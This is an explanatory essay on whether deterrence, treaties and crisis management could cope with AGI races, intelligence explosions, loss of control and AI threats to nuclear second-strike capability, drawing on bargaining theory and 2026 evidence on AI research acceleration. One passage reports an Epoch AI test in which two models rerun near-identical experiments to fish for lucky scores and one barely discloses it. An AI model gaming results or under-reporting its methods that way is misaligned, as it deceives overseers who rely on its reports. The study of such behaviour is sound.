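# Can deterrence, treaties and crisis management handle the most extreme AI scenarios?

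## The three tools and the scenarios that would test them

Deterrence, arms control and crisis management are the main tools hostile states use to keep their rivalry from ending in disaster. They took their modern form in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Scholars of international relations now ask whether the same tools would work on advanced artificial intelligence, which in the worst cases could give one country power over all the others or escape human control. These scholars mostly have the United States and China in mind as the rivals.

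### Deterrence, arms control and crisis management

Deterrence means preventing an action, either by threatening punishment for it or by making it unlikely to succeed, which is called denial. The threat of punishment meant that a Soviet leader who attacked the United States in 1970 had to expect retaliation from missile submarines that the Soviet navy could not reliably find. NATO also used denial, keeping armoured divisions in West Germany so that Soviet generals could not count on a quick victory there.

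Both ideas carry over to AI, at least in theory. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, considers how a state might protect its AI projects from attack. One contributor, Karl Mueller, counts hardening or hiding the facilities as denial and the threat of retaliation as punishment, and adds reassurance and rewards as a further option. Mueller also sees a weakness in punishment. A threat to retaliate works only if the state can identify the attacker, which is easy after a missile strike on a data centre but may not be after a cyberattack or an act of sabotage.

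Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Since neither side trusts the other, a serious treaty also needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

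Crisis management is what leaders do to keep a confrontation from becoming a war that neither side wants. They try to slow events down and leave the opponent a way to retreat. When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave the two sides several days to bargain. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The next year the two governments set up a direct communications line between their capitals.

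### What the tools depend on

These successes rested on four conditions that are easy to take for granted.

The rivals could observe each other. Satellites could count missile silos, which are hard to mistake for anything else. There is much less to count with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even the specialists who test AI systems measure their abilities imprecisely and often miss some, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few civilian uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see military and commercial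 secrets that governments don't like to reveal.

They also had time to respond, because a new bomber or missile took years to build and the other side could usually match it before it mattered. Threats of retaliation and treaty clauses on violations are of little use if the offender has already won by the time anyone notices the offence.

States could believe each other's promises at least some of the time. This includes threats and, less obviously, the assurances that must accompany them, because a state that gives in must trust that it will not be punished anyway. Treaties require more trust, because each party must believe that the other will still want to keep the bargain in five years, when it may be stronger.

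Finally, each government faced a counterpart it could deter or bind by agreement. The Cuban bargain was possible only because Khrushchev had a country to lose and enough control over his own forces to order the missiles home.

### Four extreme scenarios

The scenarios that worry these writers involve AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as that between people and field mice. Getting from AGI to superintelligence might take decades, or it might take months if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI.

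*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks that feedback loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, which raises the total research effort if there is enough compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) for the experiments the new researchers want to run. More effort then yields more capable models. The result is an explosion if the loop is strong enough to speed up with compute held fixed, but progress merely continues if experiments become the bottleneck.

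Suppose that within months one state uses such an explosion to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against all others and to keep doing so. A rival government that needs a year to build a comparable system, or just to agree on what its spies are telling it, would respond too late. The leading state's promises would also be hard to trust, because it could offer to share its gains but nothing would hold it to the offer once it was dominant. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, challenges this scenario. He argues that even a massive economic and conventional military lead would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Rendall and colleagues relay a more modest objection from other sceptics, that even a brilliant design still has to be procured and manufactured.

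Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A government could lose control of a military system, or a company of a research model. Deterrence needs a counterpart who fears a loss and a treaty needs one who can sign it, and a runaway system may be neither. In international relations terms, Rendall and colleagues write, a state with superintelligence could turn the anarchy among countries into a hierarchy, but a system that escapes its makers might end up at the top of that hierarchy itself. The tools can still have some effect at an earlier stage, because rivals can threaten or bargain with the people who are building the system. Rivals share an interest in doing so, since neither would gain from the other's accident, but a race weakens that interest by rewarding whoever spends least time on safety.

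A frightened rival might also launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later rather than to pre-empt an imminent strike. Theorists of war have long treated fast shifts in power as a motive for such attacks. This scenario strains both observation and promises, because the weaker side cannot see how far the stronger side has advanced and cannot trust it to stay peaceful. Mueller separates what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. A first strike that disarms a nuclear power may not be technically feasible, but fear of one could still start a war.

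Two of Mueller's co-contributors disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but competitors have good reason to withhold the facts that would reassure a rival, and what has come out of the laboratories so far (discussed below) does not suggest that a faster race is more open.

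Dangerous capabilities could also spread to many actors. Fearon regards this as a greater threat than war between great powers, because AGI could let individuals and small groups develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run mass subversion campaigns. These actors would be hard to monitor because they are numerous and can work from rented rooms. Punishment does little against people who can hide or are willing to die, and treaties don't bind groups that never signed them. States can bind each other and the companies that make the models before the capabilities spread. After that, their main remaining option is denial, which means strengthening protections so that attacks are harder to carry out.

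### How close such scenarios may be

Much depends on when AI can do AI research without people. Forecasts have moved much earlier. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It put the chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. All of the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI.

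The measurements behind such forecasts come largely from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models now reaching up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of progress.

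METR has also assessed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. No other evidence did as much to shorten their forecast, although the estimate is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its assessors found most informative. Less than three months earlier, even under the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4 percent. Either AI research changed much faster than they had expected or the estimate is too high, and outsiders cannot yet tell which.

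The redactions also matter for the rivalry between states. If an evaluator the company invited in cannot publish what it saw, a foreign government will know even less unless it spies.

Davidson draws a more cautious lesson from the same assessment, separating two claims that forecasts often combine. The evidence strongly favours an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately favours an intelligence explosion after that date. A doubling of pace without a compute shortage so far rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

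Figures from other laboratories are less dramatic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, records no significant speed-up in progress at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. AI was already writing most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The measured result deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though it is older.

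OpenAI falls somewhere in between. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its data from November are patchy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

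The most direct test of whether AI can do original AI research comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method, and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, still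 could not fully match it.

This is only one task, and newer models have since overtaken both original contestants. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. But the weakness this task exposed appears elsewhere. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities have accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can therefore reward correct answers. A computer can't check in the same way whether a research question is worth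 a month of compute.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such discrepancies to argue against the short forecasts as a whole. At a success rate of 80 percent, the task lengths that METR's trend implies are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own research work, and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks, the correction would only move a forecast of 2027 to 2028 or 2029. Naam's other finding is a stronger objection. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle in practice grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predict. That growth rate is probably the most important figure to track, though four months is a short period to judge it by.

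The evidence suggests that AI cannot yet do AI research without humans, but plausibly could within one to three years. It does not show whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

Whether a burst of progress would give one country a decisive advantage also depends on its head start. The United States probably leads China by some months, since that is roughly how far the best openly released models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest American ones. This comparison leaves out anything either side has not released. While progress stays steady, a lead of this size is useful but far from dominance, since seven months at METR's doubling rate amounts to a factor of about four in task length. The lead would matter much more if an intelligence explosion began and ended within those months.

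The lead might not last that long. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. Theft would make a lasting American advantage less likely and the spread of dangerous capabilities more likely. It is also unclear whether both countries are pursuing the same goal. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

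No state has yet faced any of the four scenarios, so all the evidence on how the tools would perform is indirect. It consists of bargaining theory and formal models, nuclear history, draft treaties and designs for verifying compliance, crisis simulations with officials or AI models as players, and the conduct of governments and laboratories in 2026, including the dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

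## Why a sudden shift in power can lead to war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments could foresee the result, they could agree to it without fighting. Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, took up this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). His theory explains what could keep two rational governments from a deal that both would prefer to war.

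Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. In Fearon's basic model, such a range always exists because war always costs something.

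Secrecy can keep states from finding a compromise that would avoid war. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they have reason to bluff. In 1904 many Russians underrated the Japanese army. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise but could not correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in full how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a powerful AI system would face a similar problem if proving what the system can do also helped a rival copy or defeat it. Rendall and colleagues add that a hidden cyberattack could already have crippled one side's forces, leaving that side overconfident as it enters a confrontation.

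States can also fail to make a deal when they have no secrets from each other. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. A rising state would like to offer a declining one concessions, but some of them would come later, when the rising state will be strong enough to withdraw them. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

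German and Austrian leaders had this fear of Russia in 1914. Russia could have promised to go easy on Austria's interests in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be tempted to push harder there, whatever its original intentions. The fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

### A worked example

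A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a shift in power has to be before it leads to war. Two states contest a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period costs each side 10 and settles both periods, so the winner takes 200. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning that war, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to it. In peacetime the rising state makes the demands, and the declining state can only accept or fight.

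Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.4. A war in the second period would then be worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to it, so the rising state will have to leave it 30 in that period. The rising state can hand over at most the whole first prize of 100 now. Peace is therefore worth up to 130 to the declining state, more than the 110 it would expect from war now. The rising state also gains from peace, because it could give up 85 now and 30 later and keep 85, whereas war now would bring it only 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70.

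If the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.05, a later war would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 to it. It would then give up everything rather than fight, so the rising state could take all 100 in the second period. Peace is therefore worth at most the 100 available in the first period, while an immediate war is worth 110, so the declining state attacks. A 60–40 split in each period would have been better for both, giving the declining state 120 instead of 110 and the rising state 80 instead of 70, but nothing could make the rising state keep to that split in the second period.

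The outcome depends on which state makes the offers. In the preventive-war model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining state makes them. The rising state would then accept 85 in the second period, because war would be worth only 85 to it (95 minus the 10 it would lose by fighting). The declining state could keep the other 15, which raises the value of peace to 115 and removes its reason to attack. But if each side would lose only 5 by fighting, attacking would be worth 115 to the declining state and peace at most 110, so it would attack even when it makes the offers. Attacks from which leaders expect to lose little, such as sabotage of a data centre, are more dangerous for that reason.

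Powell's general condition is that war follows when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. For patient states in a contest without a fixed end, this becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause an attack. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, so the risk of war depends heavily on whether nuclear retaliation would remain possible despite advanced AI.

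Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes where striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares these to a standoff between two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than duel. A state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. An AI-enabled cyberattack that works only against an unprepared target could create such an advantage. However, the historical evidence that first-strike advantages alone cause wars is weak. Leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet Fearon finds none who reasoned that this made war unavoidable.

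A concession can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In later work, which Powell extends, Fearon found that states can bargain peacefully over things that confer power as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. The danger comes from sudden jumps. Computer chips can change hands in small lots, so rivals could in principle adjust their shares gradually. A trained AI model is much harder to divide, since whoever obtains one copy has the whole model.

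### What leaders believe about AI

The declining state in the example knows how far its chances will fall, but a real government would have to guess. Suppose it assigns probability x to a fall to 0.05 and 1 − x to a fall to 0.4. Peace is then worth at most 100x + 130(1 − x), which drops below 110 once x exceeds two-thirds. If the government thinks the larger fall is 75 percent likely, it expects at most 107.5 from peace, so it attacks. At 50 percent, it can expect up to 115, so a deal is still possible.

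This calculation depends on a government's estimate of the shift, not on the rival's actual AI. The more worried government, if wrong, starts a war over a shift that a bargain could have covered, while the calmer one loses the whole second prize if it is wrong. Forecasts of AI progress moved sharply over a few months in 2026, and a government's estimate could cross such a threshold just as fast.

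Beliefs of this kind already affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response from the US government. The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare, but could also persuade them that they must not let a rival build it first.

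The fullest study of these beliefs is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They examine how the approach of AGI would affect international politics, leaving aside whether it is technically close, and set out the variables that push states towards preventive attack. According to the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds of an attack are high when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and highest when they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

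Each of these expectations corresponds to part of the bargaining model. Growth and military advantage determine how far the weaker state's chances in a war fall. Speed determines whether they fall all at once or gradually enough for the two sides to keep adjusting the terms. If the lead is temporary, the weaker state can wait, because it loses less by accepting a bad deal for a year than by accepting one permanently.

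It is unclear whether an early lead in AGI would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats both temporary gains and self-reinforcing advantages as possible outcomes.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The theory makes that judgement plausible, because leaders would have to hold several strong beliefs about an unfamiliar technology at once and also think that an attack could succeed with bearable losses. Between nuclear powers, it is especially hard to believe that the losses would be bearable.

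Their other main finding, which is less intuitive, is that an attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than from one trying to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose the state with the monopoly has a 0.9 chance of winning now, and that its chance will fall to 0.5 when a rival catches up. War now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170. Peace is worth at most 100 + (0.5 × 100 − 10) = 140, so the state attacks, even though its chances are falling by less than in the earlier case that led to war. A state that can already win almost everything is hard to win over with concessions, because the rival has little left to offer. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

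This finding should worry Washington as well as Beijing. If the United States reached AGI first, it would have a monopoly to defend and could have its own motive for a preventive attack, although discussions of such attacks usually present China as the frightened party.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's theory to AI but reaches a more worrying conclusion than Burdette and Demelash. It concludes that the same two obstacles to a deal, above all the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Since the theory is the same, the disagreement is about how large and sudden a shift in power leaders will expect. Burdette and Demelash have the better case for now, while a decisive AI advantage is still speculative. Their estimate would be harder to defend if one country visibly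 pulled ahead.

### Reassurance as an alternative to threats

One response to the danger is to deter states from racing for AI dominance. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), for example, states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) objects to basing peace on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

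Resilience reduces how much power a state expects to lose. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States strengthen its AI ecosystem and prepare to counter new AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. A state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack to prevent it. In the worked example, a peaceful deal would be possible if the declining state's later chance of winning were above 0.2.

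A rising state can also narrow the gap itself. Fearon notes that it may even have an incentive to give away some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. The great powers of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe did something similar when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make compensating gains. An AI leader could share computing power or access to its models, but this would help a competitor, and it would narrow the gap only if what the leader shared really was a source of power.

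Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure rivals without giving up its lead. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and they look for ways to make a promise not to trample believable.

The difficulty appears in the paper's formal model, in which a leading state is either restrained or aggressive and only it knows which. It sends a costly signal of good intentions, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

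Spending money to show good faith does not help in this model. An aggressive state would spend the same amount, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is dominant. This holds whether the state pays at once or has to keep paying whatever it does. The problem is therefore harder than ordinary deterrence, where a government can show its resolve by paying for a mobilisation that a bluffing government might not think worthwhile.

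A penalty for breaking the promise works better. Leaders can make public pledges, so that a breach would damage their reputation at home and abroad. They can also put up something valuable that they lose only if they break their word. In the basic model, either method restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as everything that state expects to gain from dominance. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a country that dominates the world may care little about its reputation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

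Intentions can change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new administration may want different things, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. In the model, a rival attacks if it thinks the probability of such a change is greater than *c/V*, where *c* is its loss from war and *V* is its loss from being trampled. If trampling would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it thinks the probability is above one in ten. If war would be nearly as bad as trampling, the rival will tolerate a much higher probability.

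The strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, removes the option to attack. A country could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or AI that refuses to use them even when its own government orders it to. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check both that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. Even a harmless-looking system might help invent a weapon or build a successor without the safeguards. A guarantee that survived every new generation of AI would also be dangerous, because it could lock in a bad principle. Rendall and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that AGI itself could help countries make binding commitments.

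Patell and Guest divide their proposals into measures that the United States could start now and more speculative ones. Diplomacy is the simplest place to start, though private assurances prove little because they are easy to give. The government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI to behave. It could also put officials with a record of restraint in charge of military AI, tighten the rules for using AI inside government, and let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons.

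Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order. Presidents have launched limited strikes without its approval, including those on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A reform would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces, so a fast, automated first strike could escape it. Covert action rules also have gaps, because a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders or delay it. Public reforms of this kind could backfire if rivals took them as a sign that powerful AI weapons were close.

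Patell and Guest list devices built into AI hardware among the nearer-term measures. These devices could in principle block dangerous capabilities, but the technology is not ready and might need several years of development.

The speculative proposals are more forceful. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it after an attack. Money would work poorly because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Chips would work better because American companies could use them remotely while peace lasted, but the host country could still seize or destroy them. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike.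 Both depend on machines that can correctly identify the attacker, even though each side has a strong incentive to fool them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

The available measures are mostly weak, and the stronger ones don't yet exist or would be politically very hard to accept. But weak measures can still help when a rival is unsure how much danger it faces. In the worked example, reassurance only has to bring the declining state's perceived chance of a disastrous fall below two-thirds. Patell and Guest make the same point about real governments, which may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one against them. A rival that expects to catch up also needs protection only until it does. Patell and Guest's measures would probably fail against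 a government certain of all the worst assumptions.

### From conditions to odds

Bargaining theory can show which combinations of power, trust and expected losses from war would make an attack rational, but not how often they will occur. Fearon concedes that secrecy and the lack of any authority above states are always present, so neither can explain by itself why only some disputes end in war.

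It is also unclear from history how often shifts in power lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. Both claims can be true, because preventive motives can be present in every war and also in many crises that end peacefully.

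In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States never launched that war. Powell uses the letter to illustrate a different commitment problem, in which a state attacks because keeping the peace has become too expensive, even though deterrence still works. An endless AI race could create a similar temptation if governments came to see the cost of keeping up as worse than war.

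The basic models also treat each state as a single rational actor. Powell relaxes this assumption and shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in power. An available peace deal could still fail because the leaders who must sign it expect to lose office.

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most for AI: how far a rival's chances in a war would fall, how quickly they would fall, and what losses an attack would bring. Between nuclear powers, all three depend heavily on whether the weaker side could still retaliate.

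## Whether advanced AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. When two rivals both have this capability, striking first is suicidal, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. Countries protect their weapons in different ways. The United States divides its arsenal among silos, bombers and submarines, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks.

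Fearon's "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains why the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would limit the advantage of an AI lead. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an army before it could reach the cities behind it, so a state's safety depended on its wealth and population. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent.

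A country leading in AI could escape this auction only by disarming its rival or blocking the retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage. He expects sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib are unsure this would work, but think the danger is serious either way. They argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence stays intact, but that if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take extreme risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whoever wins.

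Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they discussed three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons, intercepting them after launch, or cutting off the people who would order their use.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

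An attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher and destroy them all at nearly the same moment. Even with a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, the attacker would sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time, assuming each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic disturbances and the wakes that satellites can sometimes detect. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites that spot submarines, and underwater drones that then follow them. The sensors would have to cover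 tens of millions of square miles, including waters the rival defends. The rival could jam them or send out decoys that play recordings of a submarine. It could also keep its submarines close to home or, as one of Fearon's colleagues suggests, in a large lake.

Truck-mounted launchers are probably easier to find. AI can search satellite images much faster than human analysts, which shrinks the area an attacker would have to bombard. But even in a country far behind in AI, crews can hide launchers under netting, move them at night and build dummies. AI can also help the hider. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND's Edward Geist that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy does not endorse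 so strong a claim.

These countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The advantage never came close to allowing the US a disarming strike, but it shows that a weakness can last for years.

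AI could improve submarine detection faster than shipyards can build submarines to evade it. Construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*). In a thought experiment in a paper published by OpenAI, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's service life. The speedup is an assumption, not a forecast, but it identifies the weak point in the case for deterrence, which is that a new kind of submarine takes decades, even though netting and decoys can be ready within months.

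### Stopping the missiles

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads, which travel at up to 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's arsenal, but certainly not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help design better interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like from a rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it.

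Cost has also favoured the attacker. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to reverse this by automating design, paperwork and much of production. If interceptors cost $100,000, building more of them would make sense.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support that reversal. Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Getting the interceptor down to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and materials.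 Some of it might, since some satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Even equal prices would matter, though, because a country that AI had made much richer could outspend its rival.

A missile defence also wouldn't need to stop a whole arsenal if a first strike had already destroyed most of it. This combination is more plausible than a perfect strike or a perfect defence, but if the strike missed even one submarine, the defence could still face 200 warheads.

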